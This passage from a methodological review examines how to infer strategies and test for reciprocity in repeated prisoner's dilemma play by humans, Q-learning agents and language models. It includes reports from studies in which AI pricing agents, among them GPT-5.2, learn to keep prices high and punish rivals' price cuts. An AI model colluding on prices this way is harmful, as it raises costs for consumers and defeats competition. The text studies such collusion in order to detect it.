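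AllC and tit-for-tat each mispredict about a quarter of the moves, AllC because the agents defect after two defections in a row, and tit-for-tat because they cooperate after a single defection. The other three candidates do worse. Whether AllC or tit-for-tat fits a particular agent better depends on how often that agent's partner happened to defect twice in a row. The average gap between the two is about eight moves, enough to produce odds of thousands to one.

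SFEM would therefore estimate that about half the agents play AllC and half play tit-for-tat, with a tremble of about 23%. It would classify most individual agents with high confidence. In fact, the agents are identical, none plays either strategy, and none makes mistakes. If tit-for-two-tats were added to the list, its estimated share would be 100% and the tremble would fall to zero.

The most obvious sign of this problem is an implausibly high tremble. The analyst can also sort the supposed errors by what happened in the previous two or three rounds. Real trembles should be about equally common after every history, but here all of AllC's errors come after two defections in a row. A third check is to use the estimated mixture to predict play against new partners. If a partner alternates between C and D, the estimates imply that half of these agents will defect regularly, but none ever does.

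### What changes with trained agents

For trained agents, the population is the set of agents that a training procedure can produce, whereas in studies of people it is usually the group from which the researchers recruited their subjects. If 60 out of 100 training runs produce tit-for-tat, the 60% share applies to the algorithm, payoffs and settings used in those runs, because changing even one setting, such as the learning rate, creates a new population.

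Each independent training run counts as one observation, however many games the agent plays afterwards. Suppose a team trains ten agents, six of which learn tit-for-tat, and records 100 games from each. The estimated share of tit-for-tat agents is 60%, with a standard error of about 15 percentage points. Treating the 1,000 games as independent observations would wrongly reduce that error to 1.5 points. Recording more games helps identify each agent's strategy, but a more precise estimate of how common each strategy is requires more training runs.

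Treating games as subjects also lets SFEM assign one agent to several strategies, as the results for GPT-5.2 show. An analyst with only one language model can still use SFEM to summarise how its play varies between games or prompts, but the resulting shares don't represent proportions of different types of agent.

Agents that train together are not independent either. If two agents learn by playing each other, one may cooperate only because the other learned to reciprocate. In the extreme case where partners always learn the same strategy, 50 pairs provide only 50 observations, and the standard errors are about 40% larger than a calculation based on 100 agents would give. The bootstrap should therefore draw whole pairs, or whole populations if many agents train together in each one. Romero and Rosokha used a similar method with people, drawing groups of participants who had played one another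 and then individuals within each group.

Trembles also need a different interpretation. A Q-learning agent that still explores makes random moves by design. If it picks a move at random in 10% of rounds, half of those picks will be the move it would have made anyway, so the tremble probability should be 5%. The analyst can fix it at that value or switch exploration off. A deterministic agent that plays without exploration can't make random errors, so any mismatch with its assigned strategy means the strategy is wrong. When the agent is a Q-table, the analyst can check SFEM's estimate against the table.

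Language models usually sample their moves, and a setting called temperature controls how random the sampling is. Even at a fixed temperature, the randomness varies with the situation. Suppose a model prefers cooperation by 4 units of log-odds after CC and defection by 2 units after CD. At a temperature of 1, it makes the less likely move 2% of the time after CC and 12% of the time after CD. A single tremble probability can't match both rates, so a strategy with a separate cooperation probability for each situation fits better. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduces the rates to about 0.03% and 2%, so shares estimated at one temperature may not apply at another.

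A major advantage of studying trained agents rather than human subjects is that researchers can choose their partners freely. With learning switched off, every agent can play the same scripted partners, whose mix of cooperation and defection distinguishes the candidate strategies. The estimated share of each strategy then depends much less on how the agents happened to play against one another.

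## Does cooperating after a partner cooperates show reciprocity?

An agent that cooperates more often after its partner cooperates than after its partner defects seems to be reciprocating. The simplest way to measure this is to subtract one cooperation rate from another:

P(C | partner cooperated) − P(C | partner defected)

Both rates depend on the partner's previous move but not on the agent's own. Against a partner that chooses C or D at random, the difference between them is 1 for tit-for-tat and 0 for AllC and AllD, as it should be. But partners rarely choose at random. They may respond to the agent, have trained alongside it, or never change their behaviour. The difference can then be large even for an agent that ignores its partner.

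### How the simple difference misleads

If the partner cooperates in every round, no round follows a defection, so the agent's rate of cooperation after a defection is zero divided by zero. The difference between the two rates is therefore undefined rather than zero. With only a few defections, the difference can be calculated, but the estimate is very imprecise.

Pooling the records of several pairs can produce a difference even when no agent responds to its partner. Suppose a researcher trains 100 pairs, and both agents always cooperate in half of them and always defect in the other half. In the pooled data, every move after a partner's cooperation is a cooperation and every move after a partner's defection is a defection, so the difference is 1, the highest possible value.

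A milder version is harder to spot. Suppose the agents in half the pairs cooperate 90% of the time whatever happens, and the agents in the other half 10% of the time. Nine in ten of the partners' cooperative moves come from the cooperative pairs, so the cooperation rate after a partner cooperates is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. The rate after a partner defects is 0.18, a difference of 0.64. Sorting the same rounds by both players' last moves gives cooperation rates of 0.89 after CC, 0.50 after CD or DC, and 0.11 after DD. That looks like a semi-grim strategy, although no agent plays one. Calculating the rates separately for each pair removes the difference.

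Inertia can produce the same difference within a single pair. Suppose an agent repeats its own last move 90% of the time and ignores its partner, which plays tit-for-tat. The partner's last move copies the move the agent made one round earlier. If that move was C, the agent cooperates now if it has since repeated its move twice or switched twice, so the probability of cooperation is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. If that move was D, the probability is 0.18. The difference is again 0.64, although only the partner is responding to the other player's moves.

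Comparing only rounds in which the agent made the same last move solves this problem. The agent cooperates 90% of the time after either CC or CD, and 10% of the time after either DC or DD, so its partner's last move makes no difference. The comparison needs more data, however, because CD and DC each occur in only 5% of rounds.

It also assumes that the inertia lasts one round. If the agent instead repeats its move from two rounds earlier 90% of the time, its rates against the same partner are 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1, which are exactly the rates of a tit-for-tat player that errs 10% of the time. No statistical adjustment can separate the two explanations, because the partner's last move is always the same as the agent's move two rounds earlier. To separate them, the analyst needs a partner that sometimes departs from tit-for-tat.

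Agents that are still learning can also appear to reciprocate when they don't. Suppose two learners' cooperation rates each rise steadily from 10% to 90% during training, and neither reacts to the other's last move. Over the whole run, each agent's cooperation rate is about 0.21 higher after its partner cooperates than after its partner defects, because most of the partner's cooperation comes late in training, when the agent also cooperates more. Holding the agent's own last move constant only lowers this difference to 0.18. Dividing the run into ten equal blocks and calculating the difference within each one lowers it to below 0.01. Freezing both agents before recording their play removes the trend.

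The two learners may still have influenced each other during training, since each one's rewards depended on the other's moves. But we can't infer from this whether the trained agents would respond to a defection.

### State dependence and lasting differences

Economists face the same problem with data on jobs and shopping. People who worked last year are more likely to work this year. One possible reason is that having a job makes it easier to keep or find one (true state dependence). Another is that people differ in lasting ways that the data don't record (unobserved heterogeneity). *Approximate conditional inference for panel logit models* credits the economist James Heckman with stressing the need to distinguish true state dependence from the "spurious" kind that heterogeneity produces, since the two can require different policies.

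*Identification of Average Marginal Effects in Fixed Effects Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2021) applies the distinction to shoppers who keep buying the same brand. They may have formed a habit or find switching costly, or they may have preferred that brand all along. In employment data analysed in *Identification of Dynamic Panel Logit Models with Fixed Effects* (2021), a model that didn't properly account for lasting differences between people made state dependence look about twice as strong.

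Studies of couples come closer to repeated games. If a husband and wife both work, one spouse's job may affect the other's decision to work, or the two may share traits that make both likely to work. *Simultaneity in Binary Outcome Models with an Application to Employment for Couples* (2022) notes that these explanations are hard to tell apart. Agents that trained together pose the same problem, because training may have given both a tendency to cooperate.

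A common statistical model keeps the possible influences separate:

log-odds of cooperating = αᵢ + β × own last move + γ × partner's last move

Cooperation counts as 1 and defection as 0. Each agent i has its own constant αᵢ, called a fixed effect, which represents its general tendency to cooperate. β measures an agent's inertia, and γ measures its response to its partner. The agent that repeats its last move 90% of the time has a β of 4.4 and a γ of 0.

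An analyst can sometimes remove the constants without estimating them. An agent that cooperates with a fixed probability produces the sequences C, C, D, D and C, D, C, D equally often, whatever that probability is, because each contains two cooperations and two defections. An agent with inertia but no response to its partner produces the first sequence e^β times as often as the second, or 81 times as often for the 90% agent. *Approximate conditional inference for panel logit models* develops a method of this general type and outlines an extension to two rounds of inertia.

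### What fixed effects can and cannot repair

Fixed effects solve the pooling problem. In the example with cooperation rates of 90% and 10%, the constants absorb the gap between the two kinds of agent, and the estimate of γ falls to zero if the records are long. Pairs that always cooperate or always defect drop out of the estimation, because an agent that never changes its move gives no evidence of what affects its choice.

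For the same reason, fixed effects don't help when a partner's play never varies. They also can't account for a trend, because each constant stays the same for the whole record. Adding a separate constant for each stage of training removes a trend that all pairs share, but not a trend specific to one pair.

Using a constant for each pair instead of each agent can even remove genuine reciprocity from the estimate. Suppose a grim trigger agent plays one partner that always cooperates and another that always defects. From the second round on, it always cooperates with the first and always defects against the second. The pair constants absorb this contrast, even though it comes from the agent responding to its partners.

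Short records cause a subtler error. Suppose many agents each toss a fair coin in each of three rounds to decide whether to cooperate. Among the agents that cooperate in round one or two, the average rate of cooperating after their own cooperation is 5/12, or 42%, instead of 50%, so the agents appear to alternate. Fixed-effects estimates have a similar weakness, known as the incidental parameters problem. Each new agent adds another constant to estimate from a few rounds, so adding agents doesn't remove the error. *Identification of Dynamic Panel Logit Models with Fixed Effects* notes that estimating all the constants by maximum likelihood is inconsistent for this reason. Researchers who study software can usually avoid the problem by recording thousands of rounds and analysing each agent separately.

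Many of these methods also assume that the explanatory variables don't react to earlier outcomes. A tit-for-tat partner violates this assumption because it copies the agent's previous move. *Sufficient Statistics for Markovian Feedback Processes and Unobserved Heterogeneity* (2025) examines models that allow such feedback alongside inertia and individual differences, and works out how many periods of data they require.

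Finally, using a single γ means assuming that the agent responds to its partner the same way whatever its own last move was. Win-stay-lose-shift responds to its partner in opposite ways depending on whether it last cooperated or defected. Against a random partner these responses cancel out, so both γ and the simple difference are 0 even though the agent reacts to every move its partner makes.

### Three possible tests of reciprocity

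The analyst can avoid this cancellation by measuring the response to the partner separately after each of the agent's own moves. The response is pCC − pCD after the agent cooperates and pDC − pDD after it defects. The last column of the table shows a third comparison, pDC − pCD, which the economist Yves Breitmoser uses to test for reciprocity.

| Strategy | pCC − pCD | pDC − pDD | pDC − pCD |
|---|---|---|---|
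| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Semi-grim | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Extort-2 | 0.39 | 0.33 | −0.17 |
| Repeats own last move 90% of the time | 0 | 0 | −0.8 |
| AllC | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Tit-for-tat passes all three tests. Grim trigger punishes a defection but never rewards a partner for returning to cooperation. Win-stay-lose-shift also punishes a defection, but after its own defection it cooperates with a partner that defected and keeps defecting against one that cooperated. Semi-grim cooperates more after its partner cooperates, whether it cooperated or defected itself, yet it scores 0 on Breitmoser's test.

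### Breitmoser's case that people cooperate without reciprocity

Breitmoser (2015), in *Cooperation, but No Reciprocity*, argues that people in laboratory experiments play semi-grim strategies, and that such strategies are not reciprocal. Breitmoser compares the two players after a round in which only one of them cooperated. If players are reciprocal, the one who cooperated should punish the defection, and the one who defected should return the favour. The player who defected should therefore be more likely to cooperate next, so pDC should be higher than pCD. If the two rates are equal, players neither punish nor return favours in this sense.

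The working paper *Cooperation, but no reciprocity* (Breitmoser, 2013) covers about 37,000 decisions by 748 people in 18 treatments from four experiments, using only the second half of each experiment, when behaviour had largely settled. Average cooperation rates were close to 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1. An earlier draft of the paper (Breitmoser, 2012) cites a similar pattern that Rapoport and Mowshowitz reported in 1966, with rates of 0.81, 0.43, 0.37 and 0.22.

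Breitmoser tested whether pCD and pDC were equal by estimating both in each treatment, allowing for individual differences. One treatment had too little cooperation to analyse. In 13 of the other 17, the two rates did not differ significantly at the 1% level. All four exceptions came from Dal Bó and Fréchette's experiment.

This is weaker evidence for equality than it may seem. Breitmoser treated a difference as systematic only if it was significant in at least half the treatments, and many of the estimates were imprecise. In one treatment, the confidence intervals ran from 10% to 46% for pCD and from 19% to 56% for pDC, so the true gap could be large. The estimate of pDC was also higher than that of pCD in 16 of the 17 treatments, and the average gap was about 8 percentage points. If the true rates were equal and the estimates unbiased, a split at least this lopsided would occur with a probability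 of about 0.0003.

The result may depend on how the analysis allows for individual differences. Breitmoser used random effects, which assume that a person's general tendency to cooperate is unrelated to the explanatory variables. But one of those variables is the person's own last move, which clearly depends on that tendency. Simple averages of people's individual rates are less one-sided, with pCD higher in five treatments. The data therefore suggest at most a small average gap in the direction of tit-for-tat.

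Breitmoser also derived the equality from theory. Suppose both players use the same memory-one strategy and choose with some randomness, but cooperate more often when they expect to gain more from it. The last round then affects the gain from cooperating only by changing how likely the partner is to cooperate next. Players cooperate more after CC than after DD, so the gain must be larger when the partner is more likely to cooperate.

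Now suppose that pDC were higher than pCD. A player in CD faces a partner in DC, who would be relatively likely to cooperate. The player in CD would then have the stronger incentive to cooperate, so pCD would have to be higher than pDC, which contradicts the assumption. Assuming that pCD is higher also leads to a contradiction, so the two rates must be equal. The equality follows from how closely these players anticipate each other's moves.

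The theory fits the data only partly. The equilibrium that Breitmoser built on this argument predicts less cooperation after CC as future rounds become more important, but people cooperated more. Backhaus and Breitmoser later concluded that people's strategies can't be explained as responses to expected payoffs. They suggest that people expect cooperation after CC and defection after DD, and randomise after other outcomes because they are unsure what to expect.

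### Does the average hide reciprocal players?

Heller and Tubul object that pooling people who behave differently can produce equal averages. They sorted their subjects into five groups by cooperation rate. In the table below, suspicious tit-for-tat is tit-for-tat that defects in the first round.

| Group resembles | Rate after CD | Rounds after CD | Rate after DC | Rounds after DC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
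| AllD | 16% | 957 | 9% | 3,653 |
| Suspicious tit-for-tat | 39% | 2,603 | 52% | 2,908 |
| Grim trigger | 26% | 2,500 | 16% | 2,165 |
| Tit-for-tat | 29% | 4,158 | 75% | 1,814 |
| AllC | 61% | 787 | 56% | 467 |
| Everyone | 31% | 11,005 | 35% | 11,007 |

People who nearly always defect account for a third of the rounds after DC but only 9% of those after CD. Because they rarely cooperate after either, they lower the overall cooperation rate after DC much more than the rate after CD. Without them, the rates are 33% after CD and 48% after DC. Here, the pooling problem hides a response rather than creating the appearance of one.

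The gap of 46 percentage points in the tit-for-tat group is probably too large. Heller and Tubul used the rates after CD and DC to form the groups, and people in this group had only about four rounds each after DC, so some may have been included because they happened to cooperate in most of those rounds. Even with this bias toward tit-for-tat, the group's four rates after the first round are about as far from tit-for-tat as from a semi-grim strategy that cooperates 37% of the time after CD and DC. The mixture models discussed earlier give conflicting answers about whether individuals play semi-grim.

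### Why the verdict depends on the definition

Even if Breitmoser is right that everyone plays semi-grim, a semi-grim player scores 0.6 and 0.2 on the first two tests, so it still takes account of its partner's move. Breitmoser's results support this, since in all 17 treatments people cooperated significantly more after CC than after CD and DC combined, and significantly more after those two than after DD.

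Both conclusions can hold because Breitmoser's test measures whether the partner's last move matters more than the agent's own. The average effect of the partner's last move is half of (pCC − pCD) + (pDC − pDD), and the average effect of the agent's own last move is half of (pCC − pDC) + (pCD − pDD). Subtracting the second from the first leaves pDC − pCD, the quantity Breitmoser tests. This difference is 0 both for semi-grim, where each effect is 0.4, and for AllC, where each effect is 0.

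A score of 0 can thus come from an agent that weighs both moves equally or from one that ignores both. For example, a trained agent might observe only the two players' total payoff in each round, which is 6 after CC, 5 after CD or DC, and 2 after DD. After a total of 5, it can't tell who defected, so pCD and pDC must be equal. But it could still learn to cooperate more after a total of 6 than after 5, and a partner that defected would then receive less cooperation.

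Breitmoser's definition suits a question about motives, such as whether players treat a partner who wronged them differently from one they wronged. A broader definition, contingent reciprocity, requires only that the partner's cooperation causes the agent to cooperate more and the partner's defection causes it to cooperate less. Semi-grim, tit-for-tat and Extort-2 all meet this definition if their cooperation rates reflect real responses to the partner, which takes an experiment to confirm. Win-stay-lose-shift meets it only when it cooperated in the previous round.

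The broader definition matters more for a partner deciding how to play. Against a semi-grim agent, as calculated earlier, the partner averages 2.25 points per round by always cooperating and only 1.5 by always defecting. An agent that repeats its own last move 90% of the time cooperates in half of rounds whichever the partner does, so the partner averages 1.5 points by always cooperating and 3 by always defecting.

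## Which experiments separate reciprocity from correlation?

Watching two agents play can't rule out causes other than reciprocity for a correlation between their moves. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) compares how strongly five language models' moves depend on their own last move and on their partner's, and notes that this comparison doesn't identify what causes cooperation. To find the cause, an experimenter has to choose the partner's move and see whether the agent's next move changes.

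### Flipping one move

Suppose two players have reached a history h, and the agent makes move a in the current round. Its response to its partner is

R(h, a) = P(C next | h, a, partner's move set to C) − P(C next | h, a, partner's move set to D)

"Set to" means the experimenter imposes the partner's move, whatever the partner would have chosen. Everything else up to that point is the same in both terms. Contingent reciprocity requires R to be positive. For a memory-one agent, R is pCC − pCD after the agent cooperates and pDC − pDD after it defects.

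With a frozen policy, the experimenter can measure R directly:

1. Switch off learning, let the agent play its usual partner for a while, and save the complete state of the game, including any hidden state or prompt.
2. Make two copies. Keep the agent's current move the same in both, but have the partner play C in one and D in the other.
3. Record the agent's next move and several more rounds.
4. Repeat from many saved states.

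If the partner follows the same script in both copies after the forced move, any later difference comes from the agent. If the partner returns to its own strategy, the later rounds show how the two players react to each other.

This test can separate agents that can't be told apart by their ordinary play against tit-for-tat, such as a tit-for-tat player that errs 10% of the time and an agent that usually repeats its own move from two rounds earlier. The first has an R of 0.8. The second has an R of 0, because flipping the partner's move doesn't change what the agent did two rounds earlier.

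Flipping only one of the opponent's moves may not reveal reciprocity. Tit-for-two-tats ignores one defection after a run of cooperation, so the experimenter should also try forcing two or three defections in a row.

If the policy is deterministic, one pair of runs is enough for each state. If it randomises, the number of runs needed in each arm, for an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% significance level, is about

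n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a difference between cooperation rates of 55% and 45% takes about 390 runs per arm. Between 95% and 85%, it takes about 140.

Using the same random numbers in both copies can greatly reduce the number of runs needed. Suppose the agent cooperates whenever a random number between 0 and 1 falls below its cooperation probability, which is 0.55 in one copy and 0.45 in the other. The copies then differ only when the number falls between those values, and in each such case only the copy with the higher probability cooperates. About 80 pairs of runs would be enough.

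### Forced price cuts

The best-known test of this kind uses pricing algorithms. Two sellers face a problem like the prisoner's dilemma, because they earn more if both charge high prices, but each can gain in the short run by undercutting the other. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) trained pairs of Q-learning agents that chose among 15 prices and remembered both prices from the previous round. On average, the agents gained 85% of the extra profit that a monopoly would earn over competing sellers.

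To find out what kept prices high, the researchers took the final strategies from 1,000 training sessions. In each, they forced one agent to cut its price for one round to the level that would maximise its immediate profit, then let it return to its learned strategy. The other agent responded by cutting its own price, and both prices gradually recovered, usually within five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut lowered the first agent's total discounted profit.

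Calvano and colleagues also tried cuts of other sizes. When both agents had been charging 1.78, the second agent's next price was about 1.54 regardless of the size of the cut. After small cuts, both agents charged less than the forced price before raising their prices again. The researchers argue that this overshooting makes sense as punishment but would be hard to explain if prices were only drifting back to a resting point.

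Agents that couldn't use punishment made much smaller gains. Without memory, they priced almost competitively. When the discount factor fell to 0.35, the gain dropped to 16%, and the coarse price grid alone could account for about 12%.

### Cooperation without reciprocity

Other researchers found high prices even among agents with no memory, or with no concern for future profits. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, call this "spurious" collusion, because the agents could earn more by undercutting each other. Collusion is "genuine" if the threat of punishment sustains the high prices.

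They traced the difference to how the agents explored. With optimistic starting values, every action starts with a higher value than it can earn. Trying an action lowers its value, so the agent then tries another. With random exploration, the starting values are neutral and the agent tries random actions less and less often.

In their simulated market, each unit cost 1 and the monopoly price was 2. Agents without memory settled on prices well above cost if they had optimistic starting values. If they explored at random, they settled at about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. The same was true of impatient agents, which remembered one round but gave almost no weight to future profits. Patient agents that explored at random earned more than 80% of monopoly profits. These patient agents punished price cuts that the researchers forced, but the memoryless and impatient agents with optimistic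 starting values did not.

Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, explain how memoryless agents can come to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. Each player has $2 and decides whether to put it into a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor g, between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally. If g is 1.2, each gets $2.40 when both contribute and $2 when neither does. A lone contributor gets $1.20 and the other player $3.20.

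Each agent stores just one value for cooperating and one for defecting, and updates only the value of the action it took. This can produce a cycle:

1. While both agents cooperate, an occasional random defection earns $3.20, so the value of defecting rises until one agent switches to it.
2. The other agent soon switches too. Defecting now earns only $2, and because both agents defect in almost every round, its value falls quickly.
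3. The agents rarely cooperate during this phase, so the value of cooperating stays close to what mutual cooperation used to earn. Once the value of defecting drops below it, both agents go back to cooperating.

Banchio and Mantegazza call this link between the agents' estimates "spontaneous coupling". In their mathematical approximation, which assumes that both agents start with the same values, the cycle is possible only if the exploration rate is below 1 − √((2 − g)/g), which is 18% for g = 1.2 and 67% for g = 1.8. Both agents learn to defect above this threshold. Below it, the result depends on the starting values, but agents that enter the cycle prefer cooperation at least half the time (86% of the time with g = 1.2 and 10% exploration).

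These agents' moves are closely correlated, and each tends to stop cooperating soon after the other does. But once frozen, each agent has a single preferred action whatever its partner just did, so its R is 0. If learning stays on, forcing the partner to defect lowers the agent's payoff from cooperating and can lead it to defect too. The test then measures how the learning process reacts, which may be important in practice but isn't part of a fixed strategy.

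### When agents punish cooperation too

A fall in price after a forced price cut doesn't establish reciprocity. In *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, Epivent and Lambin (2024) found that price wars also followed forced price rises, which help the other seller. Calvano and colleagues respond that this behavior is still genuine collusion, because even grim trigger can punish any departure from the agreed price, but they find it puzzling that agents would learn this by trial and error.

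Win-stay-lose-shift produces a similar result in the prisoner's dilemma because its R is −1 after its own defection. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) reports that the most successful Q-learning agents in a simplified pricing game learned this strategy. Experimenters should therefore force both cooperation and defection after each of the agent's moves and check the sign of the response as well as its size.

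Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the pricing test on 1,024 frozen pairs. The second agent lowered its price after a forced cut in 1,013 pairs and after a forced rise in 960. In 914 pairs, all 225 combinations of last-round prices eventually led back to the same price or price cycle, so the pair would recover from any disturbance. Trained pairs returned to their earlier prices in 99% of trials, after 5 rounds on average, but pairs with randomly filled value tables also returned in 70% of trials, after 14 rounds on average. Recovery alone is therefore weak evidence of a punishment strategy. Overshooting is also weaker evidence than it first appears, because a value table can produce any sequence of prices on the way back.

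The researchers then calculated the most profitable way to deviate against each frozen partner. A one-round price cut lowered profits in 92% of pairs, as in the original experiment, but the best plan, which could include many deviations, raised profits by 17.5% on average. The gain was still 10.4% in five pairs trained with the original study's stopping rule. These results are strong evidence that the punishment doesn't make high prices each agent's best choice. They don't overturn the narrower causal finding that a price cut makes the other agent lower its price.

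Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also paired agents from different training runs. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price, the average price fell from 0.67 to 0.13. Agents whose original pairs had settled on the same price did no better when matched with each other, so different target prices can't explain the drop. When the agents faced a scripted grim trigger partner that began by cooperating, 77% undercut it within four rounds and set off permanent punishment.

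One likely reason is that the agents had little useful experience outside their usual play. A forced move can create a history that the agent rarely or never saw in training, so its response may come from values it barely updated. In the 2020 experiment, random exploration alone updated each table entry about 20 times on average. But most exploration happened early, when the other agent was also choosing largely at random, so those values could have been out of date by the end. Counting how often the agent visited each state late in training would help show which responses to trust.

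### Twin runs with language models

Researchers have also looked for punishment in the ordinary play of language models. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes a study by Fish and colleagues that found patterns consistent with punishment in a statistical model of the agents' prices. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, show why this is weak evidence. They found the same kind of pattern, a positive link between an agent's price and its rival's previous price, in a model that had no reason to punish because its goal covered only the current round's profit.

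Tran and Yu copied running markets, forced one agent to cut its price in one copy, and used the same random seeds in both. They also compared copies without a forced move. Models running on the researchers' own servers gave matching answers in 94–98% of calls, but models accessed through OpenAI's interface did so in only 23–45%, which made their results noisier. The researchers also confirmed that the test detected models instructed to punish.

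In a pricing game, even a seller that cares only about current profit would match 29–44% of a rival's price cut, so only a larger response suggests punishment. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player that cares only about the current round would defect whatever its partner does, because defecting always earns more in that round, so the baseline response is zero.

A forced price cut separated two trained agents that looked the same in ordinary play. The researchers trained a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, against a partner that copied its last price, and separately against one that kept undercutting it unless stopped by a price war. Each trained agent then played a copy of itself. Both pairs charged about twice their costs and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. The researchers then forced one agent in each pair to cut its price by 10%. The agent trained against the copying partner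 didn't respond, so the cut was profitable. The agent trained against the undercutting partner matched the cut in full, and the cut lost money.

Even this result was fragile. Only four of nine training runs against the cheater produced agents that made a 10% price cut unprofitable, and cuts of up to 5% were generally still profitable. The agents never learned to start a price war on their own. When Tran and Yu forced price wars during training, the agents learned to use them, but in three of four runs they did so only in situations similar to the forced ones. Testing from a single saved state could therefore be misleading.

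Among the models that Tran and Yu prompted without further training, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. It matched a 10% cut almost exactly, while a seller maximising current profit would have matched only 37% of the cut. But GPT-5.2 reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, which shows that an agent can respond strongly to its partner without achieving much cooperation.

### Random partners and hidden moves

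An experimenter can test for reciprocity without copying the game by having the partner choose each move with a coin toss. Nothing in the history can then affect the partner's choice, so the difference between the agent's cooperation rates after the partner's C and D moves is the causal effect of that move, averaged over the histories that arise with this partner.

However, an agent with a long memory may recognise that such a partner is unresponsive and start defecting whatever the partner does. R would then be close to 0, even though the same agent might reciprocate against a tit-for-tat partner. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) reports that when a language model played against a partner that always cooperated, its probability of defecting rose sharply once its reasoning indicated that it had identified the partner's strategy.

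Assigning different partners to the same agent tests whether a partner's strategy affects how the agent plays. *SODE* (2026), for example, compares how much language models cooperate with generous and extortionate partners. If the experimenter controls everything else, a difference in cooperation shows that the partner's strategy has an effect. It doesn't show which of the partner's moves the agent responds to, and the two players' moves can still influence each other throughout the game.

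Randomizing only some of the partner's moves keeps its play closer to what the agent normally faces. For example, the experimenter could replace the partner's move with a coin toss in 5% of rounds and compare the agent's next move after the tossed Cs and Ds. Collecting 390 of each would take about 15,600 rounds. If the pair usually cooperates, few of the tosses will test how the agent responds after its own defection.

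Another option is to hide the partner's moves from the agent by showing it random ones instead. If this doesn't change how the agent plays, it probably isn't using its partner's moves. The experimenter must also hide the payoff, since an agent that cooperated can work out its partner's move from whether it earned 3 points or 0. Showing a random C or D is safer than showing a blank observation, which the agent may never have seen in training.

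Hiding the partner's moves during training tests whether an agent can learn to cooperate without that information, not whether it reciprocates. In *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, Q-learning agents that saw only their own past prices still learned to keep prices high, by punishing their own deviations with lower prices later. Forcing such an agent to cut its price would produce what looks like a price war, even though the agent can't see what its rival does. A test of reciprocity therefore has to force the partner's move and measure the agent's response.

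### Removing the future

An agent that does respond to its partner may do so only because cooperation will bring it more reward later. *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation* (Reuben and Suetens, 2011) describes an experiment designed to separate this motive from a willingness to reciprocate even when there is nothing left to gain.

In one experiment, 180 participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a 60% chance of another round. One player in each pair moved first. In the main treatment, the second player chose how to respond to cooperation and to defection, both if the game would continue and if this was the last round. The players learned which case applied only after these choices were made. The second player's choices therefore didn't depend on guesses about what the first player would do.

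The table shows how often the 30 players who moved second in this treatment chose each strategy. Each strategy's two letters give the response to cooperation and then to defection.

| Strategy | If the game continues | In the last round | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional defection | D, D | D, D | 44% |
| Reputation building | C, D | D, D | 33% |
| Strong reciprocity | C, D | C, D | 6% |
| Unconditional cooperation | C, C | C, C | 5% |
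| Other | varies | varies | 13% |

Reputation building and strong reciprocity produce the same play until the last round. Most of the conditional cooperation in this experiment was strategic, though 30 people are too few to estimate the rarer strategies precisely. In two control treatments, players knew before choosing whether the round was the last, and in one of them the second player also saw the first player's move. Cooperation rates in both were similar to those in the main experiment, so the unusual way of collecting choices probably didn't cause the result.

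An experimenter can run a version of this test on a language model by telling it that the current round is the last. A Q-learning agent would need a last-round signal during training, because otherwise its table has no entry for that case. Any cooperation in the last round would also need a different interpretation, because an agent that learns only from its own payoffs gains nothing by cooperating then. The most likely explanation would be that it hasn't learned what the signal means.

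## What do reinforcement learners turn out to play?

If a Q-learning agent remembers only one round, a researcher can read its whole strategy from its value table and use it to check what an analyst would infer from its moves. Kasberger and colleagues did this for thousands of trained agents and compared them with people playing the same games. Other researchers have trained agents to influence how their opponents learn, and often report that these agents discover tit-for-tat. Their evidence ranges from the agent's exact cooperation probabilities to its score against a single scripted partner.

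### Twelve versions of the game

In every version that Kasberger and colleagues studied, players earned 25 points each when both defected. When only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the cooperator earned 12. Mutual cooperation earned each player 32, 40 or 48 points, and the discount factor was 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 0.95. Earlier experiments had covered eight of these twelve combinations with human players, and the researchers ran laboratory sessions with 240 people for the other four.

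For each combination they trained 1,000 pairs of agents, and each pair stayed together throughout. After about 9,000 rounds, the agents chose at random less than 1% of the time, although training went on far longer. The table shows how often the agents cooperated in the 1,000 rounds after learning stopped, followed by the figure for people.

| Discount factor | Mutual cooperation pays 32 | Pays 40 | Pays 48 |
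|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% / 8% | 0% / 21% | 3% / 45% |
| 0.75 | 0% / 19% | 0% / 60% | 31% / 68% |
| 0.9 | 9% / 36% | 39% / 80% | 66% / 89% |
| 0.95 | 38% / 52% | 55% / 83% | 60% / 88% |

People cooperated more than the agents in all twelve versions, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. In one of the other four (a discount factor of 0.9 and a payoff of 40), the gap was not significant even though it was 41 percentage points. The test compares rankings, and that version had only six independent groups of people. Most pairs of agents cooperated either nearly always or hardly at all, so many ranked above the human groups even though the average pair cooperated far less.

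The human figures also include early games, when people were still learning. In their last game, participants in the four new treatments cooperated in 86% to 99% of rounds, so comparing trained agents with experienced people would widen the gap.

### What the value tables contain

At a discount factor of 0.5, more than 90% of agents learned to defect unconditionally. More varied strategies appeared when cooperation paid more and the future counted for more. These are the percentages of agents with each strategy in the four most favourable versions:

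| Strategy | 0.9, pays 40 | 0.9, pays 48 | 0.95, pays 40 | 0.95, pays 48 |
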